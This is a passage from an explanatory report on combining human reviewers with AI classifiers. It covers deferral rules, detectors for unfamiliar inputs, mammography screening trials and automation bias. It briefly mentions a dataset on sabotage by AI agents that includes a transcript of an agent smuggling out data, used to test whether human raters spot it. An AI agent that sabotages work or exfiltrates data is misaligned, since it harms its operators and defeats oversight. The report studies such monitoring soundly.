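Improving on the model was harder in Xu and colleagues' study. On its 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and human majorities 49.9%, partly because the researchers looked for datasets on which models beat laypeople. The opportunity was 8.9%, which puts the risk at 27.9% and the ceiling at 77.8%, almost the same ceiling as in Shi and colleagues' later study. But when exactly one side was right, it was the model about three times as often as the people, whereas the two were nearly even in the later study. A chooser therefore had to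 be far more selective in Xu and colleagues' study. The best rule gained only 0.4 points over the model, and the study was much too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, a model alone and the two together. It compared the combination with whichever did better alone, using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference by the standard deviation so that results from different tasks can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

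The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so the combinations did somewhat worse than the better of the person and the model working alone. They beat people alone by 0.64. Researchers who leave out the model's own score can therefore easily report a success when the model would have done better by itself.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people beat the model, the combination beat both, with an effect of +0.46. Where the model was better, the combination did worse than the model, with an effect of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same set-up for different tasks:

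| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output, so their average is weak evidence about projects that split the cases between people and the model.

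It also provides little evidence about unfamiliar data. The researchers recorded the type of task, the type of model and whether participants were experts, among other things, but not whether the cases resembled the model's training data. They cite Liu and colleagues' experiments with young defendants and short biographies, but their analysis has no category to separate such cases from familiar ones.

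Review may be more useful on unfamiliar data, because the model's accuracy falls and people may then be more accurate than the model. This is plausible for the Maven analysts, who were much more accurate than the model, but less so for the unfamiliar defendants in Liu and colleagues' study, for whom people and the model were about equally accurate. A project has to measure whether its own reviewers are more accurate than its model, and by how much.

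### When the model is far ahead

Some models are so much more accurate than the available reviewers that reviewers who corrected every model error would still add many more errors than they fixed. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system whose AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives its accuracy on complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* as 83%. Generalist doctors who could consult reference materials reached 36%.

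Those two figures limit the values in the table. The system is wrong on 17% of cases, so the opportunity can't exceed 17%. The risk must be 47 points larger than the opportunity, because the system is 47 points more accurate than the doctors. Even if the doctors corrected all of the system's errors, there would be 64 cases in every 100 that the system got right and they got wrong. If the doctors' errors were unrelated to the system's, the doctors would correct about 6 errors in every 100 cases and be wrong on about 53 cases that the system got right.

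A generalist who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would do a great deal of harm on these cases. The accuracy gap is narrower on common emergency cases, where EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports 80% accuracy for the system. IT之家 reports that this is 1.7 times the doctors' accuracy, which implies that the doctors scored about 47%.

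The comparison leaves open whether some doctors could usefully review the system. As IT之家 points out, specialists or teams normally handle cases as hard as the journal's, and the study didn't include them. The study used simulated cases and, according to EconoTimes, did not establish what would happen to patients.

The doctors also had to find a diagnosis themselves, whereas a reviewer checks the model's. Checking can be easier, as it was for people who rejected wrong labels on photographs, but reviewers may also do worse because seeing the model's answer can bias them towards it. A test that hides the model's answers measures what people know independently of the model, so a project should follow it with a small trial of the review screen.

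### How many model errors to collect

The correction rate depends only on cases the model got wrong, so its precision depends on how many of those the test contains. For a true rate *p* and *n* model errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is widest when *p* is 0.5. In that case, a margin of ten percentage points requires *n* = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.10)², or about 96. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so it is sensible to plan for about 100 known model errors.

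The number of cases needed depends on the model's accuracy. Collecting 100 errors takes about 290 cases if the model is right 65% of the time, and about 5,000 if it is right 98% of the time. Small pilots can contain too few errors to give a useful estimate of how often reviewers correct them. For example, a model that is 95% accurate makes about 10 errors on 200 pictures. If a reviewer corrects 4 of them, the reviewer's true correction rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

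Shi and colleagues had about 1,370 Sonnet errors, enough for a margin of under 3 points. But one of their datasets, on sabotage by AI agents, had only 106 questions and about 33 Sonnet errors, so its margin is around 16 points. These calculations also don't account for variation between reviewers. Only 11 people supplied the unaided answers about household robots, and another 11 might have done better or worse. If the three ecologists who will review for a project have already been chosen, the project should test those three.

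The project also needs enough cases that the model got right, because a small rate of human error on them can outweigh many corrections. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the correction rate, and *w* the share of the model's correct answers on which the reviewer is wrong. Replacing the model's answers with the reviewer's improves accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

or, rearranged, if *e* is greater than *w* / (*c* + *w*). For the reviewer who catches 90% of raccoons and mislabels 2% of foxes, the break-even point is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. If the model is wrong less often than that, she adds more errors than she fixes. Estimating a 2% error rate to within one point takes about 750 cases that the model got right.

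Scoring mistakes can distort the table more than chance does. Shi and colleagues found that leftover early data had given one unaided group about seven answers per question, while the aided groups had about three. Votes that combine more answers are more accurate, so the model's help appeared to do harm. On another dataset, their software silently discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, such as "1. TRUE". It discarded almost none from one aided group, whose screen controlled the format, so that form of help looked better than it was.

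The ground-truth labels can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues found a transcript in which an AI agent had smuggled out data, but the label apparently recorded only whether the agent's sabotage had succeeded. Raters who correctly called the agent suspicious were therefore marked wrong. With only two possible answers, one bad label can move a case from the opportunity cell to the risk cell, so the disagreements are worth rechecking by hand before counting them.

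### Putting unfamiliar cases in the test

Even a large and carefully scored test gives the wrong answer if it contains only familiar cases. Take the invented mix of familiar, changed and new pictures from earlier. Suppose that the familiar pictures the model gets wrong are mostly blurred or half-hidden animals, which defeat people too, while snowy boars and raccoons give people much less trouble. Suppose also that the reviewer is wrong on 4% of the pictures the model gets right. For 1,000 pictures, the results might be:

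| Pictures | Number | Model errors | Correction rate | Errors fixed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 750 | 15 | 20% | 3 | 29 |
| Changed appearance | 200 | 60 | 70% | 42 | 6 |
| New animals | 50 | 50 | 90% | 45 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | 72% | 90 | 35 |

A test on familiar pictures alone would suggest that the reviewer adds almost ten errors for each one she fixes, and the project would drop human review. On the full mix, she fixes 90 errors and adds 35. If the new animals were ones she doesn't know either, such as raccoon dogs, her correction rate could be close to zero.

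Public test sets are a poor substitute for such cases. Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-5-mini may have been trained on some of their questions, which would make those questions more familiar to the model than data from a real project.

The most direct source of data is a random sample from the new site or season. With the mix above, 2,000 pictures would include about 100 errors on new animals and 120 on changed appearances, enough to estimate each correction rate separately. If new animals make up only 1% of pictures, the same precision takes about 10,000 pictures. It takes less work to train a version of the model without a known class, such as boars, and then test it on that class. But this can overstate how well reviewers correct errors, because they probably know boars better than the new animals that turn up later.

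Whichever method the project uses, reviewers need a "none of these" option, and the ground truth should include the animal's real name. The project should also keep separate results for each kind of picture, because the overall correction rate changes with the mix of pictures. In the example, a reviewer who saw only the 250 unfamiliar pictures would fix 87 errors and add 6 while doing a quarter of the work.

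## Choosing which cases go to a person

A project that sends reviewers only the unfamiliar pictures needs a rule for picking them out before anyone has looked at them. The simplest rule uses the model's confidence. Other rules use a score designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, or are learned along with the classifier.

### A threshold on confidence

DeepFaune's users choose their own confidence threshold. Research on classifiers that may decline to answer goes back to the 1950s and offers a way to choose the threshold by comparing expected losses. Suppose a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and passing a case to a person counts as a loss of *c*, which covers both the person's time and the chance that they mislabel it too. If the model keeps the case, the expected loss is 1 minus its confidence, so it should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. For example, if an ecologist's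 time on one picture counts as a loss of 0.05 and she mislabels 5% of pictures, *c* is 0.10 and the threshold is 90%.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes how a project with only two classes can set two thresholds on a single score. A skin clinic's model might answer "harmless" when the probability of melanoma is below 2% and "melanoma" when it is above 70%, and pass cases in between to a doctor. The thresholds don't have to be symmetrical, because missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy.

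This calculation assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated, which isn't true when it labels a raccoon "fox, 94%". It also assumes that *c* is the same for every case, although reviewers are better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes them all to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

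### Scores that look for unfamiliar inputs

Softmax discards how high the scores are overall, while the energy score keeps this information. To compute it, one raises *e* to the power of each class score, adds up the results, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign. High energy means weak evidence for every class. The raccoon's first set of scores (4, 1 and 0) gives an energy of about −4.1, and the set that was five points lower gives about +0.9. Both produced "fox, 94%", but a threshold on energy can be set to send only the second to a person. Like the softmax variant with the added constant, this rule misses a raccoon that gets a high fox score.

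A second method stores the features of every training picture and measures how far a new picture lies from its nearest neighbours among them. The result depends on what the features record. A ringed tail never helped the model tell deer, foxes and boars apart, so the features may barely record it, and the raccoon may then lie close to the foxes. A snowy boar may lie far from every training picture even though the model labels it correctly.

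Developers can also use disagreement among models to choose cases for review. They train, say, five copies of the classifier from different random starting points and flag the pictures that the copies classify differently. The copies may differ when the training data contain little that helps classify a picture. But if all five have learned the same shortcut, such as relying on water to identify seabirds, they can all give the same wrong answer.

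Whichever score a project uses, it has to choose a cut-off. It can use ordinary held-out pictures to set the false alarm rate in advance, for example by choosing the cut-off that flags 10% of them. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector will catch depends on which ones the project encounters, so it can't be set in advance.

### What gets past a good detector

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 80% of these and 10% of the rest.

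| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |

The reviewer gets 1,140 cases, of which 14% are unfamiliar. If she recognises 70% of those, she finds 112 of the original 200. If she had looked at 1,140 cases chosen at random, only about 23 would have been unfamiliar and she would have found about 16, so the detector is well worth using. If she also mislabels 2% of the 980 familiar cases, she introduces up to 20 new errors.

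She misses 88 of the unfamiliar inputs, 40 because they never reach her and 48 because she doesn't recognise them. If the detector caught 90% of unfamiliar inputs instead of 80%, she would find 14 more. If she recognised 80% of those that reach her instead of 70%, she would find 16 more, so a better field guide may be as useful as a better detector.

Someone can audit a random 5% of the unflagged cases to estimate how many errors got through. That is 443 cases, which include about two of the 40 errors on average. Even if the auditor recognises both, 38 wrong labels stay in the records.

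A 5% audit doesn't measure the number of missed cases very precisely either. Two finds suggest a total of 40, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to about 144. Even if there are 40, the sample has a 13% chance of containing none of them, which a project manager could easily take for good news. Repeating the audit helps. After ten batches of this size, the auditor would have seen about 20 missed cases, enough to estimate the total to within roughly half. The auditor should have more time and better references than the ordinary reviewer, because an auditor who also overlooks 30% of unfamiliar inputs will underestimate the total by 30%.

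### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

A detector flags what is strange to the model, whether or not the reviewer would do any better. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced, takes the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account. The method trains a classifier and a deferral rule to make as few errors as possible between the model and the person. The version that later work builds on comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

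L(*h*, *r*) = E[ (1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) · 1{*m* ≠ *y*} ]

where

- *x* is the input, *y* its correct label and *m* the reviewer's answer
- *h*(*x*) is the classifier's label
- *r*(*x*) is the deferral rule, which equals 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model keeps it
- 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false
- E means the average over all cases.

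The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the reviewer's errors on the cases deferred to her. Suppose the model keeps 800 of 1,000 pictures and gets 40 wrong, while the reviewer takes the other 200 and gets 20 wrong. Then L is 60 / 1,000, or 6%. The model's errors on the 200 deferred pictures don't count, because nobody uses those answers. A project can also add a penalty for each deferral, so that cases don't go to the reviewer when she would reduce the error only slightly.

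Madras and colleagues' original objective has the same two parts, but it scores the probability that the model or the person assigns to the correct answer instead of counting errors. They proved that if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer is equivalent to the older method with a fixed penalty for each deferral.

When the reviewer's accuracy varies, the best possible rule is to defer a case if the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. For example, the model should keep a case if its confidence is 60% and the reviewer is right on only half of such cases, but defer if its confidence is 90% and the reviewer is right on 95% of such cases.

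Developers can't train a neural network by counting errors directly, because a small change to its weights usually changes no labels and so gives no hint of which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more class with its own score, and apply softmax to all the scores together. For each training example, the loss is

−log *p*(correct label) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *p*(defer)

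The first part rewards the network for giving probability to the correct label. The second rewards it for giving probability to "defer", but only on examples that the reviewer got right.

Suppose that among pictures of a certain kind, 70% show foxes, 20% deer and 10% boars, and the reviewer labels 90% correctly. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these four figures divided by their sum, 1.9, which gives 37% for "fox", 11% for "deer", 5% for "boar" and 47% for "defer". Because "defer" has the highest probability, the picture goes to the reviewer. If she were right on only 60% of such pictures, "fox" would have the highest probability and the model would label the picture itself.

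One could instead train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict when the reviewer is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the classifier can only draw a straight line. The reviewer is perfect on the larger group, whose classes no straight line can separate. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. Joint training leaves the larger group to the reviewer, so the classifier can fit the smaller one properly.

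The method needs the reviewer's own answers on many training examples, which few projects have. Madras and colleagues suggest that pooled answers from many people could be used instead, since people tend to make similar errors.

### Several reviewers, new ones and tired ones

A project may have a volunteer, a paid analyst and a mammal specialist to choose from. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Mozannar and Sontag's loss was first extended to several experts in 2023. Each person becomes an option alongside the classes, with a cost that combines their errors and their fee. Say a wrong record costs 1, the specialist is right 98% of the time and charges 0.10 per picture, and the volunteer is right 90% of the time and charges 0.01. The volunteer is slightly cheaper overall, at 0.11 against 0.12. On pictures of martens and polecats, where the volunteer might be right only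 60% of the time, the specialist is the better choice.

Volunteers also leave, and new ones arrive with no track record. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) trained a system to use a few of a person's past answers to predict which new pictures that person would label correctly. On a ten-class photograph collection, the smallest version used 20 answers per person. They report that accuracy quickly approached that of a system trained on complete records. However, the people were simulated, and each was perfect on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two. Such a consistent pattern is much easier to detect from 20 answers than a real volunteer's habits.

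*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the available reviewers and their reliability to change while the system is running. For each case, the system chooses a label or a reviewer and receives feedback only on whether that choice was right, so it chooses at random some of the time. With three classes, two reviewers and a random choice on 5% of cases, 2% of all cases go to a reviewer by chance, whatever the model's confidence, which works much like a small audit. Another 3% get a random label. Few projects would accept that in their records, so a practical version should restrict the random choices to reviewers.

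Reviewers' accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine annotators of everyday photographs whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session, even though they had passed the dataset's attention checks.

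Mou and colleagues make the deferral score depend on the time as well as the image. One version learns a separate deferral score for each position in the work session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from case to case and takes as input whether the reviewer's latest checked answer was right. As the reviewer tires, the model decides more cases without review.

The researchers tested this on sequences of 50 photographs, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy declined most sharply, person and model together were 93.7% accurate with the recurrent version and 90.4% with ordinary learning to defer. For the annotator who gained least, the figures were 94.8% and 93.9%. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points,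 though the smallest could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, though feedback mattered more when a simulated reviewer departed from her usual pattern. A project could therefore try a much simpler method first, such as plotting each reviewer's accuracy against time at work and sending fewer cases during the hours when accuracy is low.

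In a test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of a radiologist's working week from a study of fatigue and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The system's chance of ranking an X-ray with a given finding above one without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Because the pattern was exaggerated, this result shows that the method works but doesn't estimate how much a hospital would gain. They also note that the system receives a reviewer's results only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to her because she is tired, it can't detect when she has recovered, for example after lunch.

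### The raccoon that never reaches a person

All these methods learn when to defer from familiar data. Mozannar and Sontag assume that the training cases come from a single distribution and that each has a correct label among the model's classes. A raccoon comes from outside that distribution and has no correct label among those classes, so training has never rewarded the network for deferring one.

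The network computes the "defer" score for the raccoon picture from the same features as the fox score. Suppose the model is right on 94% of fox-like pictures in the training data and the reviewer on 92%. The rule then leaves such pictures to the model, which is reasonable given those rates, but it leaves the raccoon to the model too. On raccoons, the model is right 0% of the time and the reviewer perhaps 90%, but the rule has no data from which to learn this.

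Adjusting for the reviewer's tiredness doesn't help, because Mou and colleagues assume that only the reviewer changes while the task stays the same. It may even do harm. In the late afternoon, the rule leaves more of the fox-like pictures to the model because the reviewer is assumed to be poor at identifying foxes by then, although she might still spot a raccoon among them at a glance. Feedback can't correct this, since nobody checks the cases left to the model.

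A project that uses learning to defer should also run a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, and send a case to a person if either one flags it. It also needs to audit a random sample of cases, regardless of what the learned rule decides. Some confident errors will still get past these checks, and finding them takes a deliberate search.

### Searching for confident errors

Random checking is a slow way to find rare errors. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), give the example of a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up fewer than one page in a thousand. If the classifier is right on 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a checker has to look at about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless. Checking the pages on which the model is least sure finds errors faster, but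 a confidence threshold would catch those errors anyway. The researchers make the same criticism of choosing cases on which a committee of models disagrees.

Another way to find a classifier's errors is to pay people to look for them. In one study, workers on Mechanical Turk submitted web addresses that they thought the classifier would get wrong, and trusted judges checked the pages. Workers earned up to 50 cents per error, with higher payments when the classifier had assigned more confidence to its wrong answer.

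The researchers needed several attempts to get the rules right. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers added an immediate display of the classifier's answer. Workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, which were easy to find and of little interest. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier had got them wrong. Splitting the job into two tasks, one for pages wrongly flagged and one for pages wrongly left unflagged, solved much of the problem.

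The researchers compared the final version with a standard check, in which people inspect a random sample spread evenly across the model's range of confidence. For hate speech, the model had misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the model had classified as harmless with 100% confidence. The errors also had enough in common for a new model to learn from them, which suggests that workers had found whole types of pages that the classifier was missing, not just isolated mistakes.

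These percentages don't measure how often a project's classifier is wrong, because the workers deliberately searched for errors. Such a search also finds only the errors someone thinks to look for. That may be enough for a wildlife project. An ecologist can list the animals that live near the cameras but are missing from the classifier's list, find photographs of them and run the classifier on each. In an afternoon, she could learn that it labels raccoons as foxes, before any raccoon appears on camera.

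Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search so that people only had to label the cases it selected. In one experiment, the training data contained black dogs and cats of every colour except black. The resulting classifier could rely on colour and confidently call a white dog a cat. Their method looks for such errors among the cases that the model has confidently put in one class:

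1. It sorts the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
2. It asks a person to label one case from each group.
3. It then keeps choosing the next group to sample, favouring those that have produced the most errors so far and those it has sampled too little to judge.

The pet pictures included groups of white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The search soon shifted its labels from the white cats, which the model classified correctly, to the dogs. With enough labels for 20% of the cases, it did better than choosing at random, choosing the least confident cases, or choosing those farthest from the training data by either of two measures. The last comparison suggests that distance scores can miss confident errors, because such errors are not always far from the training data.

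The method depends on errors clustering together and on the available features separating them from correct predictions. If the features don't distinguish raccoons from foxes, the raccoons are spread among the foxes and the search is no better than chance. The study also counted any confidence above 65% as high, which would be a low threshold for many projects.

Bansal and Weld (2018) objected on different grounds in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*. The search gets as much credit for its twentieth white chihuahua as for its first, so it keeps looking where it has already found errors. When they rebuilt the pet experiment, the best policy under that scoring mostly returned near-identical tabby cats beside a cage. They instead scored errors by how well they represented the other confidently labelled cases, which gave less credit for repeats and produced a more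 varied set. A project needs variety here because one raccoon is enough to show that the list lacks raccoons, and the next label is better used to find another missing animal, such as an otter.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a later method that, unlike the automated search, again relies on people's imagination. The method derives simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident answers, then asks workers to find cases that break them. For example, someone shown the rule "pointed muzzle and bushy tail means fox" might well think of a raccoon.

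### One reader or two

Much of this work uses simulated reviewers or small labelled datasets. The best evidence on a routing rule in real use comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, the AI system Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

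The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading, and analysed all but 19 of them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the results at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results, on cancers that screening missed, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

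| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught.

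Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. The final analysis mainly tested whether the new arrangement would miss more cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval was below the 20% limit, so the arrangement met the criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

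Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years if screening had missed them. The sensitivity figure counts all of them as successes, although some might never have caused harm. Others may have become dangerous later, and screening is meant to find those early.

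In the MASAI trial, routing accounts for the saving in work, but perhaps not for the extra cancers found, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's marks on the images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which radiologists reading alone found 13.8% more cancers with AI support than without it. AI-STREAM had no second reader to route cases to, so AI support can raise detection without routing. The review pools the two with a third study, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, but advises readers to ignore the pooled figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

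Unlike DeepFaune's threshold, MASAI's rule also guards against model errors by having at least one person review every case, however low its score. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* illustrates the risk of skipping that review. In a sample that researchers had enriched with cancers, the AI system gave the lowest possible score to 26 of 1,254 breast cancers. Radiologists had found three of these at screening and missed the other 23. If nobody had read the examinations with the lowest score, radiologists would have had 22% fewer examinations to read in this sample but would have missed three of the 949 cancers found at screening.

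Those numbers are reassuring for familiar data but may not carry over to other data. The score estimates how suspicious an image looks, not how unfamiliar it is, and MASAI took place at four sites in one Swedish region. A new version of the software can also change who gets a second reader, so a clinic that updates should check its cut-off again. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found in Norwegian screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers.

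With the safeguard that a person reads every examination at least once, routing can save at most about half the work of double reading, and MASAI already came close to that limit.

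## Showing a case so that the reviewer still judges it independently

Beside the picture, the project can show the reviewer the model's label, its confidence, an explanation of its reasoning, or nothing. The choice matters because help from a model can lead people to correct fewer of its errors, as it did for the raters in Shi and colleagues' study.

### How people come to override a model

Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they decided whether to follow a model. Half of them saw nine facts about someone, such as age, occupation and weekly work hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read short biographies and chose each subject's profession from the five that Liu and colleagues had used. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction and an explanation.

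For eight of the cases, the explanation was a set of feature scores, which estimate how much each fact or word pushed the model towards its answer. The researchers calculated the scores with LIME, a method that approximates the model near one case with a simple weighted sum. For the other eight, the explanation was the two most similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

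The recordings revealed three routes to an override:

- **A strong view of the outcome.** One participant saw that the person was a truck driver, knew that some drivers earn good money, and ignored the model.
- **A view of which features matter.** Another noticed that the model had picked up the word "university" but missed "adjunct" in "adjunct clinical lecturer", and concluded that the person wasn't really a professor.
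- **Knowledge of the model's limits.** Several people distrusted a prediction after seeing that the model had been wrong on similar cases.

An ecologist could judge the raccoon in any of these ways. She may recognise it, know that foxes don't have ringed tails, or know that the model's list has no raccoon on it. Knowing the list helps even a reviewer who can't name the animal.

People with only a weak opinion about the outcome tended to defer to the model. On the income task, participants who saw feature scores switched from their own correct answer to the model's wrong one eight times. In five of those cases, they said aloud that they weren't sure what the answer should be.

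### Why similar cases helped more than feature scores

Pooling the counts from both tasks gives the following shares of correct decisions, before and after people saw the model's output.

| Explanation | Model right: alone | Model right: with help | Model wrong: alone | Model wrong: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 73% | 88% | 40% | 21% |
| Similar cases | 68% | 88% | 49% | 44% |

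When the model was right, people did equally well whether its explanation used feature scores or similar cases. When it was wrong, their correction rate fell by about half with feature scores but only slightly with similar cases. Overall, people shown similar cases were about 71% accurate, which was better than the model alone (62.5%) or people alone (61%).

The biography screen highlighted the words with the highest scores, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". People also struggled to judge whether a precise weight was reasonable. Some rejected a correct prediction because they disagreed slightly about one feature, while others agreed with the model because they found nothing to object to.

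Similar cases appeared separately, so people could read the case itself first. They also gave people a sign that the model might be wrong. In 23 of the 78 decisions where the model was wrong, it had also been wrong on both similar cases, which never happened in the 130 decisions where it was right. People answered correctly in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55. So most successful overrides came when people could see that the model had been wrong on its own training data. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin used only examples the model had predicted correctly, and found that they had no advantage over feature scores.

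That warning would probably not appear for a raccoon. Its nearest neighbours in the training data may well be correctly labelled foxes, which would make the prediction "fox" look more reliable. A reviewer might still notice that neither fox has a ringed tail, though the study didn't test anything like this.

The sample is also too small to support firm conclusions. Only 13 people did each task, and the researchers call their numerical results exploratory. Most participants had graduate degrees. About four in ten called themselves experts in machine learning, which may have made them unusually alert to a model's limits. No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so some of the harm in the feature-score row may have come from the prediction itself.

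The models also made far more errors in the study than usual, because the researchers chose cases so that each model was right on 62.5% of them. The income model's usual accuracy was 80.8%, and the biography model's was 75.4%. If people shown similar cases had followed and overridden the models at the same rates under normal conditions, they would have been right about 81% and 76% of the time, almost exactly as often as the models alone.

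Asking reviewers which screen they prefer is a poor way to choose one. Eleven participants preferred the screen that showed feature scores, but seven of them did better with the one that showed similar cases.

### Wrong advice given to doctors

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. Mosier and Skitka, who studied it in the 1990s, described people using a machine's output as a substitute for looking and thinking carefully. To measure this bias, researchers give people wrong answers and count how many they accept.

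In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
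|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures are alarming, but part of the gap between the columns reflects the help radiologists got from correct suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many they would have rated correctly alone. Wrong suggestions also made up 30% of the main set, immediately after ten correct ones, a pattern that would be unusual for a system in actual use.

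*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing comparison by having nine readers examine the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% with the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study can't rule out some effect on experts, and Dratsch's experts were certainly affected.

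Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

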